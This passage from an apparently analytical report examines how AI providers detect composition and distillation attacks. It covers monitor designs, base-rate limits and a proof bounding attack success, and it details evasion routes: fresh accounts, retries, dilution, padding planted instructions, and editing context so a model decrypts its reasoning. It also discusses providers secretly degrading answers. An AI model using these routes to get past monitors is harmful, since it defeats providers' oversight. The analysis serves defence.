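Isak and Dressman reply that attackers write the prompts and can disguise them. An attacker can call a phishing page a website migration, but the page still captures passwords. Isak and Dressman therefore prefer to track *capability*, meaning what the outputs enable the user to do.

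The theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns the attacker's goal and not what the attacker has received. Two people can send the same prompt, and one may get a working program while the other gets a refusal. For composition, the provider needs to know which parts it has supplied, so capability seems the better basis for the record. But the provider can't tell a thief from a developer of backup software by capability alone. Isak and Dressman would keep intent as a separate signal, so that an organisation can decide how much weight to give each.

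Monitoring intent has the practical advantage of needing only the prompt, so the monitor can decide while the main model is still processing it, before the user receives anything. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads the answer must either delay it or risk stopping it after the user has received part of it. Magnet could avoid the delay by updating its inventory after each session, but the attacker would already have the latest item.

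### Checking a plan before agents carry it out

When a multi-agent system splits a task itself, the defender has all the parts in one place. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model as a verifier that reads the whole plan before any agent starts work. The verifier looks for a conflict with the organisation's policy and must cite the rule the plan would break.

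In one scenario, an employee asks for a continuous feed of customer account data so board members can view it on personal devices. The coordinating agent creates three subtasks: retrieve the records, reformat them, and publish them to an outside service. Each subtask is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the required agreement.

The study had only 14 scenarios. The verifier flagged all ten confirmed attacks and was uncertain in the other four scenarios. A scenario counted as a confirmed attack only if the verifier flagged it, so the verifier could not have missed one. It flagged none of the eight innocent plans, but eight plans are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 30%.

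Ahad and colleagues also tested fixed rules that track where data comes from and where it goes. The rules flagged nine of the ten confirmed attacks and none of the innocent plans. This result is somewhat better evidence, since the definition of an attack did not depend on the rules. Neither check would help when an attacker splits the task on their own computer, because the provider never receives the plan.

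### Detecting extraction without a checklist

An extraction campaign has no list of parts to complete. The provider can instead look at three properties of a linked group's traffic:

- **Volume:** how many distinct prompts the group sends, leaving out repeats.
- **Repetition:** how many prompts follow the same template, after the provider has removed standard instructions that common software adds.
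- **Narrow focus:** what share of the prompts concern one skill.

Suppose Fernbrook links 400 accounts that each send 25 requests a day. Each account looks ordinary, but together they send 10,000 requests a day. If 90% of those requests follow one template and 95% concern database repair, the group looks much more like a data collection effort than 400 independent programmers.

These properties are not conclusive, because a company that automates one task can have all three. The provider can then check whether the whole group moves to a new model as soon as it is released, whether the prompts ask for full reasoning, and whether they cover a skill unusually evenly. Even coverage is useful in a training set, but a company's requests normally follow the work its customers send.

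Anthropic's experience suggests that these patterns help find coordinated abuse. *Clio* (2024), the company's paper on its Clio system, reports a large cluster from many accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Investigators also traced heavy traffic from several other accounts to unauthorised resellers. Neither case involved distillation. Anthropic excluded some customers from the analysis, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

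Small or varied campaigns are much harder to detect. About 1,000 well-chosen examples can be valuable for training, and 400 accounts could collect them with two or three requests each. Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude. Those customers wrote about their own work, so there was no reason for their prompts to share a template or a narrow subject. Only links between accounts or signs of reselling could have exposed that collection.

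### How the designs compare

The published error rates can't be ranked directly, because the studies used different attacks and counted different things. TwinGate's false positive rate of under 0.2% is per request, while Brown's 2% to 3% is per conversation. If innocent customers each sent 500 requests and errors were independent, a detector that wrongly blocked 0.2% of requests would block 63% of those customers at least once.

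| Design | What goes in | What it keeps | What triggers an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor | Each new message and the conversation so far | The conversation, or a window of recent requests | A model judges that the messages form a harmful task | Parts in other sessions, or outside the window |
| Clustering | Contexts from all accounts | Cluster centres and the most suspicious contexts | A high score or accumulated suspicion, then a model's review | Parts that are dissimilar or not suspicious at all |
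| Compressed memory | Messages from many sessions | The 20 to 50 highest-ranked messages | A model's judgement of those messages | Discards parts whose importance appears later |
| TwinGate | The text of every request, without identity | Two embeddings and a decision per request | One earlier request with a similar apparent aim | First parts, common requests and long delays |
| Magnet | The assistant's outputs for one user | A row of zeros and ones | A set fraction of an expert's checklist | Unlisted attacks, several accounts and innocent users who need the same items |
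| Plan-level verifier | All subtasks in a multi-agent plan | The plan | A conflict with a stated policy | Tasks split outside the system |
| Extraction monitoring | The traffic of a linked group | Counts, templates and subjects | Unusual volume, repetition and narrow focus | Small campaigns, forwarded customers and businesses with similar traffic |

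## Setting the alarm threshold, and what no threshold can achieve

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are common. On a real service, attackers may be so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm, but it will then miss more attacks. For some composition attacks, no threshold gives an acceptable balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

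### Why most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Magnet, the detector that keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained, had a precision of about 95% and a recall of 75% in its test. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, it flagged 126 of 168 attacks and 6 of 168 innocent scenarios, a false positive rate of about 3.6%.

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. At the same error rates, Magnet would flag 75 of the 100 attackers and about 35,700 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. Only 75 of roughly 35,800 alarms would be right, or 0.2%. In general,

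$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate (the share of accounts that belong to attackers), $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. Magnet's precision was high in the test because $\pi$ was one half.

Isak and Dressman don't state the exact split between attacks and benign scenarios, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If a third of the scenarios had been attacks, the false positive rate would be 1.8% and 0.4% of the provider's alarms would be right. If two thirds had been attacks, the figures would be 7.1% and 0.1%. Chance could cause as much error, because six false alarms in 168 scenarios are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 7.5%.

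*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about conventional computer security. Its example is a small network that produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 harmless entries for two thirds of its alarms to be right.

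Evaluations of AI monitors still tend not to account for how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for misbehaving agents, such as those following instructions that an outsider planted in material they read. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the paper's own tests, one detector ranked a random attack above a random innocent session 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would have raised about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

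Providers rarely know their base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. The table does this for a detector with 75% recall.

| Share of accounts that belong to attackers | Precision if $f$ = 3.6% | Precision if $f$ = 0.2% | Precision if $f$ = 0.0075% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 79% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 91% |
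| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 4% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 9% |

### How many false alarms reviewers can handle

If people review every alarm, their capacity limits the false positive rate. With $N$ accounts and time for $C$ cases a month, the provider needs

$$f \le \frac{C - \pi r N}{(1-\pi)N}.$$

Suppose Fernbrook, the invented company that sells access to a coding model, has 200,000 active accounts and two reviewers who can handle 400 cases a month between them. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, there are 20 attackers, and a detector with 75% recall flags 15 of them. The reviewers then have time for 385 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate $f$ can be at most 0.19%. Magnet's false-alarm rate in the test would produce about 7,100 false alarms a month, which would take the two reviewers about 18 months to handle.

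Reviewers can stop taking alarms seriously if too many are false, even when they have time to check them all. At a false positive rate of 0.19%, Fernbrook's reviewers would see about 26 false alarms for every correct one. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. For half of Fernbrook's alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 0.0075%, or 15 false alarms a month.

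Very low flag rates are possible on real traffic, at least for a narrow subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. But Fernbrook's limit applies to accounts, and at 0.05% per exchange, a customer with 500 exchanges a month could have a 22% chance of at least one flag. The system also judges each exchange within its own conversation, so its low rate doesn't show what a monitor that combines evidence across accounts could achieve.

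Demanding stronger evidence reduces recall. In the test with a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor caught 85% of campaigns when it refused something in 4.3% of innocent conversations. When they tuned it to refuse something in only 1.5%, it caught 66%. Fernbrook would have to refuse something in far fewer than 1.5% of innocent conversations.

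The provider can instead wait for evidence to accumulate before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is expensive, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Suppose Fernbrook waits for several alarms about the same account. Magnet flags 75% of attackers and 3.6% of everyone else, so at those rates each alarm would multiply the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 21. Starting from a probability of one in 10,000, three independent alarms would raise it to about 48%.

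Repeated alarms are rarely independent, though. A developer of backup software who triggers the monitor this month will probably trigger it next month for the same reason. Waiting for a second alarm also works better against extraction than against composition, because someone who needs only four answers to combine may have them all before that alarm.

Another option is to monitor fewer accounts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that the base rate is higher when checks are limited to high-value decisions. If 2% of Fernbrook's customers request a particular part of the document-stealing program each month, and every attacker needs it, monitoring only those customers raises the base rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. Precision would improve by less than this increase suggests, because the remaining innocent customers resemble attackers more closely.

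### The lowest attack success any monitor can reach

These calculations assume that the monitor can partly distinguish attackers from innocent users. Sun and colleagues asked what happens when it can't, because both request the same parts through equally new identities. They found a mathematical limit that applies even to an ideal monitor. This monitor has unlimited computing power, a record of all earlier requests, every link between accounts that the provider can make, and exact information about which part of which task each request supplies. It lacks only information about who combines the answers.

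In the basic case, the attacker tries each part once and doesn't react to refusals. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For each part, one request comes from the attacker and the others come from innocent users. The monitor has no way to pick out the attacker's, so if it blocks that request with a certain probability, it blocks each innocent one with the same probability.
2. The monitor can stop a task by blocking a single part. The cheapest choice is the part with the fewest innocent requests, and to be sure of stopping the attacker it must block them all.
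3. Adding up these smallest numbers for all the tasks gives $D$, the number of innocent requests that the monitor must block to stop every task.
4. If the monitor may block only $B$ innocent requests on average, its best strategy is to make one random choice for all the tasks. With probability $B/D$ it blocks the cheapest part of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

The lowest attainable attack success rate is therefore

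$$1 - \frac{B}{D},$$

or zero if $B$ is at least $D$. Suppose one task needs three parts, which innocent users request 10, 20 and 50 times, and the least requested part of a second task has 30 innocent requests. Then $D$ is 40. A monitor that may block four innocent requests on average can stop attacks only a tenth of the time, so 90% succeed.

Sun and colleagues' data contain 11,393 matched benign requests for the parts of 91 tasks, and $D$ is 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore mean blocking 17.5% of these innocent requests. A limit of 1% allows about 114 blocks, which leaves attack success at

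$$1 - \frac{114}{1{,}998} \approx 94\%.$$

Halving attack success would require blocking almost 9% of the innocent requests.

The formula gives the success rate for the task that the monitor stops least often. A provider that cares only about the average could focus on the tasks it can stop with the fewest blocks. But every part in the data has at least ten innocent requests, so 114 blocks could stop at most 11 of the 91 tasks, and average success would still be about 88%.

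### Why recurring customers help, and why retries undo it

The limit is much less severe when innocent users are recognisable. Suppose all the innocent requests for file-uploading code come from one software company that has used the same account for years, while the attacker uses a new account. The monitor can block the first request from any new account and allow later ones. This blocks only one of the company's requests, but it stops the attacker, who was only going to make one.

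When Sun and colleagues arranged the innocent requests in stable groups like this, the ideal monitor stopped every attack and blocked only 0.8% of the innocent requests, or about one for each of the 91 tasks. The requests were the same as before, but the monitor succeeded because the grouping now contained information about who was an attacker.

Real customers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, since some return every day and others sign up, ask one question and leave. Sun and colleagues also tried hundreds of random groupings, using a rule that blocks newcomers and a 1% limit on false blocks. The median attack success rate across these groupings was 80%, and 90% of the results fell between 36% and 91%. A provider that doesn't know how its innocent customers are grouped therefore can't predict how well such a rule will work.

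Retries take away most of this advantage. If the attacker asks again through the same account, the account is no longer new and the rule allows the request. The monitor can respond by blocking newcomers for longer, but innocent newcomers also ask again, and each repeated refusal uses up more of its allowance. If $\beta$ is the permitted share of blocked innocent requests, $d$ is the share that must be blocked to stop every task in one try, and everyone may try each part up to $R$ times, the lowest attainable success rate becomes

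$$1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]},$$

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to a 1% limit, with $d$ at 17.5% when all accounts are new and 0.8% when innocent customers recur.

| Tries per part | Attack success if all accounts are new | Attack success if innocent customers recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 92% |

Part of this increase depends on how the provider counts false blocks. If it counts a customer once when all their tries fail, instead of counting every refusal, the best attainable figure doesn't change with the number of tries. But to reach that figure, the monitor must turn the affected customers away every time, because a monitor that gives each new try some chance of success will eventually let a persistent attacker through. Even an attacker who knows nothing else about the monitor can learn from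 refusals which wordings and identities tend to work.

### The test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies. One was no defence, and eight were monitors that a provider could build, including versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor. The tenth was a privileged monitor that had exact information about which part each request supplied. A policy could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

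They set the thresholds on other tasks, then measured the results on 21 of the 91 tasks and on 23 tasks of unfamiliar types. The table shows six of the policies when the attacker tries each part once. Figures in bold exceed the 1% limit.

| Policy | Attack success, 21 tasks | Innocent requests blocked | Attack success, 23 unfamiliar tasks | Innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
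| Clustering | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | **64.7%** |
| Comparison with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | **1.4%** | 48.6% | **19.0%** |
| Comparison with a list of known parts | 93.9% | **1.4%** | 83.5% | **4.6%** |
| Exact knowledge of parts, one record for all users | 0% | **22.3%** | 0% | **25.5%** |

The other four left attack success at 94.6% or higher on both sets of tasks. Every policy therefore either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests. The privileged monitor stopped every attack, but it combined all users' requests in one record, so it treated unrelated users as a single attacker. When Sun and colleagues gave it a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no innocent requests, but every attack through new identities succeeded.

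Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of the failure. Even when Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold for the unfamiliar tasks after the fact, the lowest attack success rate was 96% within the 1% limit and 60% within a 10% limit.

The results are weaker evidence about the original systems behind these monitors. All the monitors that relied on a language model's judgement used the same small model, with about two billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably recognise the parts better. The adapted TwinGate initially read only the first 64 tokens of each request, but fixing this still gave no usable threshold. The mathematical limit is better evidence against a general solution, because it applies no matter how well a monitor understands the requests.

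### Where the limit applies

The evidence comes from artificial conditions. The tasks are synthetic programming exercises, and the researchers decided how to group innocent requests because no public data show how real customers' requests are linked or who combines the answers. New identities cost the attacker nothing. The proof applies only to attacks that need a complete set of parts, so it doesn't cover extraction.

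The 17.5% figure depends on innocent demand being spread fairly evenly across the parts, each of which had between 10 and 53 innocent requests in the data. Suppose only 400 of Fernbrook's 40,000 daily requests for the four parts of the document-stealing program were for the least common part. Fernbrook could stop the program by blocking those 400 requests, which are 1% of the total. All the innocent customers who needed that part would lose it, but there would be few of them. The limit is therefore most serious for tasks made entirely of common parts.

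A provider might also object that requests for these parts are a tiny share of its traffic. They made up 0.061% of innocent requests in one of the test streams, so the privileged monitor could have stopped every attack there by blocking under 0.02% of all innocent requests. That might be acceptable to prevent a very serious harm. Sun and colleagues measure wrongful blocks among matched requests because adding unrelated traffic lowers the share of innocent requests blocked without changing which attacks succeed. An average over all traffic also hides that customers who need the parts would lose about a quarter of their requests for them.

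A provider can escape the limit by using information that isn't in the request log, such as a verified identity that connects several accounts or reliable evidence of what a customer did with the answers. It can also control how customers use the answers. For example, a coding service could run a function in its own restricted environment without handing over the code, which would make the function harder to combine with other parts elsewhere. Making new identities or repeated tries expensive also changes the assumptions behind the proof. The limit still applies if the provider only analyses the same requests further.

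### Testing a monitor before relying on it

A provider can estimate how a monitor will perform by hiding simulated campaigns in real traffic. Brown and colleagues inserted attacks at random points in a stream of innocent conversations taken from public collections of coding and web agents' work. A provider can use its own traffic, which better represents its customers. Cunningham and colleagues measured false alarms in a *shadow deployment*, in which a monitor processes live traffic but its decisions have no effect. Some alarms on live traffic may be real attacks, so reviewers should check a sample before counting them as errors.

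Measuring a very low false positive rate requires testing the monitor on many innocent accounts. If it raises no false alarms in $n$ independent innocent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true false positive rate is about $3/n$. With Magnet's 168 innocent scenarios, that bound could not be lower than about 1.8%. Confirming Fernbrook's target of 0.0075% at the same confidence level would require about 40,000 innocent accounts with no false alarms.

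Those accounts should include people who want the same parts as an attacker, and some who legitimately need all of them. The detector that raised twelve false alarms for each correct one flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of innocent sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could therefore range from 4% to 12%, depending on the mix of innocent sessions. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating this mix with every precision figure and giving a separate false positive rate for each kind of innocent session.

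The provider also has to vary the dilution, which is the amount of innocent traffic per harmful request. For a stateless monitor, the provider can measure recall and the false positive rate once, then use the precision formula for any base rate. For a stateful monitor, those rates can change as traffic grows, because the extra requests can fill its memory or add unrelated requests to its clusters. The clustering monitor caught a smaller share of campaigns when innocent traffic grew from ten to a hundred times the harmful traffic. A provider that expects one attacker in 10,000 accounts should test with well over a hundred innocent requests per harmful one.

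Duration needs a separate test. Adding innocent sessions, as Isak and Dressman did, tests dilution but doesn't show what happens when old records expire. Fernbrook could run the same campaign over an hour, a week and forty days. In the forty-day run, a 30-day log would lose the earliest records before the campaign ended.

For each run, the provider should record how much the attacker obtained before the first alarm. With a hundred times as much innocent traffic, Brown and colleagues found that 99% of campaigns completed at most 25 harmful steps before an alarm with clustering, and at most 37 without it. If a campaign was never detected, they counted all its steps. Clustering therefore helps against a long hacking operation, but an attacker who needs only four answers could finish long before the 25th step.

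A monitor should also be tested on kinds of attack that nobody used to build or tune it. With a threshold chosen to block at most 1% of innocent requests, the running-summary monitor blocked 0.6% of them on familiar kinds of task and 65% on unfamiliar ones. When Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of hijacked agents and tested them on another, none did better than chance. The same designs did much better when trained on the second collection, and one was almost perfect, but it had largely learned to recognise five fixed phrases that appeared in nearly all the attacks and in none of the innocent sessions.

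Sun and colleagues found a similar flaw in their own data. Every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters, which no attacker's request contained. Several monitors separated the two groups almost perfectly, but did little better than chance once the researchers deleted the shared text. To catch such problems, Abbasi and colleagues recommend including a simple text classifier in the comparison. If it performs suspiciously well, the test data probably contain a giveaway. They also suggest changing any feature an attacker controls. When they added 1,200 characters to the text carrying the planted instructions, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%.

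The simulated attackers should also change accounts and try again after a refusal. In one deliberately favourable test, the monitor from Sun and colleagues that compares requests with a list of known parts stopped every attack without exceeding either limit. When the attackers could try each part a second time, 99% of the attacks succeeded.

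## Responding when only the pattern is suspicious

A provider that finds a suspicious pattern usually can't be sure which of the accounts in it belong to the attacker. Its response will probably affect some innocent people, so the harm from a mistake matters as well as the effect on the attack. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | Effect on an attacker | Effect on an innocent user |
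|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows each account until the attacker adds more | Delays heavy users |
| Cumulative budget | Caps what one linkable group can collect in total | Eventually stops long-standing customers |
| Charge for new accounts or blocked requests | Makes large campaigns and repeated tries expensive | Adds a fee, and makes some customers pay for the provider's mistakes |
| Less informative answers | Makes each answer worth less as training data | Makes the model's work harder to check |
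| Identity check or trusted access | Makes new identities scarcer and easier to link | Reduces privacy and excludes people who can't qualify |
| Ban | Ends the use of known accounts | Cuts off the service, perhaps in the middle of a project |

### Matching the response to the evidence

Suppose a flagged account belongs to an attacker with probability $p$. A response prevents harm worth $H$ on average if the account is an attacker's, and costs $C$ if it is not. The response is worthwhile when $pH$ exceeds $(1-p)C$, or

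$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Fernbrook, the invented coding company, expects a campaign to succeed 60% of the time and cause a loss of $200,000 when it does, so the expected loss is about $120,000. Suppose a wrongful ban costs the customer and the company $2,000 together. If a ban always ended the campaign, Fernbrook should ban any account with more than a 1.6% chance of being an attacker's. But an attacker can open another account. If bans end only one campaign in ten, the expected loss a ban prevents, $H$, falls to $12,000 and the threshold rises to 14%.

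An identity check that stopped as many campaigns as a ban and cost an innocent customer $20 would be worthwhile if more than 0.17% of alarms were correct. Only about 4% of Fernbrook's alarms are correct, even at the highest false positive rate its reviewers can handle. On these figures, Fernbrook should check the flagged accounts and not ban them without further evidence. The calculation treats all innocent customers alike, but a developer of backup software might face the same check every month.

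### Why caps multiply with accounts

A rate limit caps requests per minute or day, while a cumulative budget caps the total over a longer period. If each account may send $c$ requests and an attacker has $N$ accounts, the attacker may send

$$N \times c.$$

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges. A lifetime cap of 1,000 requests per account would have stopped some of the busiest accounts, but together the accounts could still have sent 24 million requests. Anthropic would have needed a cap of about 42 requests per account to hold the total to one million, and an ordinary customer could use that up in a day.

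A cap works better if new accounts cost something. An attacker who wants $V$ answers needs $V/c$ accounts, so if each account costs $k$, the campaign costs

$$\frac{kV}{c}.$$

If each account cost $5 and were capped at 1,000 answers, an attacker would need $80,000 worth of accounts to collect 16 million answers. Lowering the cap to 100 would raise that to $800,000.

The provider can also apply the cap to each group of accounts it can link. If it links 5,000 accounts into 50 groups, the attacker gets $50c$ requests instead of $5{,}000c$. The benefit depends on how well the provider links accounts, and strangers who are wrongly grouped together have to share one allowance.

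### The privacy budget for statistical databases

People who manage statistical databases face a similar problem. Someone might ask for the total income of a village, then for the total income of everyone except one resident. Neither answer alone reveals an individual's income, but subtracting the second from the first gives that resident's income.

*Differential privacy*, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, deals with this by adding random noise to answers and limiting what all the answers together can reveal. Take any two databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in one person's record. A method $M$ of answering questions meets the standard if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

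$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, every result is almost as likely whether or not the database contains any one person's record. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11. The values of $\varepsilon$ for successive answers add up, so the database's keeper can set a maximum total, called the *privacy budget*, and stop answering when it is reached. A budget of 1 allows ten answers at 0.1 each, and for all ten together the factor is at most about 2.7.

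If every user has a separate budget of 1, ten users who pool their answers have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10. The factor is then about 22,000, which gives hardly any protection. Separate budgets therefore work only if the keeper knows which users are the same person or are working together.

The keeper can avoid that question by giving everyone one shared budget. This suits a statistics office that publishes a fixed set of tables, but on an AI service with millions of customers, the first few could use up the budget and leave none for the rest. The privileged monitor that kept one record for all users had the same problem. It stopped every attack but also blocked over a fifth of the matched benign requests.

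AI providers also lack a measure like $\varepsilon$ for most harmful tasks. The harm a file-sorting function can do, for example, depends on what else the attacker has. Glukhov, Han and colleagues proposed limiting how much forbidden information a model's answers can leak, and proved that such a limit inevitably makes the model less useful.

### Protecting the model's reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently focused on making answers less useful to copy, mainly by protecting the reasoning behind them. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new measures had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%.

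Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers' software as an encrypted *thinking block*, which the software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, a user could edit the part of the conversation preceding a block so that Claude would decrypt and print it. To prevent this, the system now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged. If not, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen that option, drops the block.

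Anthropic first applied this check to accounts created since 31 August, where it found the most abuse. It also applies the check to every account on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On these and some other models, only the account that produced a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

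The check on earlier messages doesn't depend on who is asking, so an attacker can't weaken it by adding accounts. Honest developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, so an attacker's edits can look like theirs. Anthropic blocked these edits for everyone, without trying to tell the two groups apart, and gave developers other ways to shorten conversations and change tools. A provider can use this approach whenever honest users have an acceptable alternative to what an attacker needs.

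*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes the other measures. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

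Charging for blocked requests matters most when the safeguard is strong. An attacker pays for an average of 500 requests per success if one attempt in 500 succeeds, but only about 1.4 if 70% succeed. A quick ban limits extraction more than composition. At the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts, two hours would allow about 70 exchanges, which is very little training data but more than enough for a program with five parts.

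The reported 90% to 99% reduction in the reasoning that distillers extract is Anthropic's own estimate. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the measures together, and doesn't know how long the reduction will last. The estimate also can't include distillers that Anthropic fails to recognise. It is good evidence that known methods stopped working well, but weaker evidence about the total amount of copying.

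OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar combination of safeguards on individual requests and investigations of whole campaigns. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI's test attacks recovered protected reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also drops reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and scans what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. OpenAI tested a chosen set of attacks, whereas Anthropic's estimate concerns live traffic, so the two results don't show which company is better protected.

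Neither result measures how much worse the copied models become. Anthropic tested this by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许, a student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The difference is too large to be mostly luck in the choice of problems.

How much it helps to hide the full reasoning depends on how well the student performed before training. If it had scored 60%, the summaries would have preserved 58% of the gain from distillation, but if it had scored 70%, only 17%. A rival that loses access to the full reasoning can still learn from summaries and answers, so cutting extracted reasoning by 99% doesn't cut the benefit of distillation by 99%. Hiding the reasoning also does nothing against composition, where the attacker wants only the finished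 function.

### Costs to legitimate developers

Some developers had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages. They can let the system drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude may then generate significantly more text, which increases the bill. According to the developer edition of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, anyone who removes passwords or personal data from a conversation must also remove all the reasoning produced after that data first appeared. Claude then continues without that reasoning, so protecting privacy can make its work worse.

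At a false positive rate just under 0.1%, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked, and may have to pay for the blocked requests. Refunding the developer after a successful appeal would reduce this cost without making deliberate attacks cheap.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning and need to see it so they can notice when an automated process goes wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. This is a serious objection to hiding reasoning, but it applies less to the newest measures. Libon and colleagues note that both companies were already summarising reasoning for earlier models, so most customers had already lost direct access to it.

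Anthropic bears some of the cost too. It reports giving up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. It also points out that the lost revenue gives providers a reason to do nothing, and that attackers can move to a less protected model.

### Quietly altering answers

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US AI companies take three immediate actions:

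- detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and act on them;
- "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts so that copying brings less benefit;
- compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that offer several companies' models.

Altering answers has an advantage over banning accounts, because a banned attacker knows to open new ones, while an attacker who receives slightly worse answers may keep paying for poor training data. The practice may not be new. Libon and colleagues cite a source code leak that showed Anthropic's system silently adding invented tool descriptions to sessions of its coding product.

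A provider that secretly gives worse answers to suspected attackers also gives them to customers it wrongly suspects. A customer who is refused can complain, reword the request or use another service, but one who receives subtly wrong code may put it into a product. When attackers are rare, most flagged accounts are innocent, so innocent customers could receive most of the altered answers. They can't report errors they haven't noticed, so the provider also loses a way to find out how often its detector is wrong.

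Attackers are more likely than ordinary customers to notice the alteration. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Most ordinary customers have no comparable system, so the alteration may do more lasting harm to them than to its targets.

Experiments by Libon and colleagues also suggest that determined attackers can recover most of the lost quality. They tested *antidistillation sampling*, a defence that distorts the original model's answers. In one range of settings, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the original model's accuracy by 20%. When the attacker could make twice as many calls as there were prompts, the student recovered almost fully at the three weakest of the five settings. An attacker with more accounts can make those extra calls more easily.

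A cap on retries is a poor remedy, because honest users also must retry when an altered answer is wrong. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test should give the attacker at least as many tries as an honest user needs. With that allowance, the student also recovered almost fully at the stronger settings. Forcing every answer to begin with the word "First", which some services allow, raised the student's accuracy by about five more points. The experiments used small models and school-level mathematics, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial services.

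A provider can get some of the benefit of secretly altering its answers without hiding what it does. It could give all unverified accounts summaries instead of detailed reasoning, tell them so, and restore the detail after an identity check. It could also add a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in word choice that may help show later that a rival trained on its answers. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it harms a wrongly suspected customer much less than a deliberate error would. Secretly altered answers are hard to justify for medical, legal or safety-critical work, where even a rare mistake could injure someone.

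### Trusted access

A provider can avoid much of this guesswork by restricting its most capable models to customers it knows. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives two examples. Anthropic offered a preview of Mythos only to trusted partners, who used it for defence, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request.

Limited release can delay distillation even if it can't prevent it. It helps less when several companies have comparable models, because a distiller needs access to only one of them. It also favours large, established customers over students, small companies and independent researchers, who may have equally legitimate reasons to use the model. Trusted access helps against composition only for parts that need the restricted model, since attackers can get simpler parts elsewhere.

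### Sharing indicators between companies

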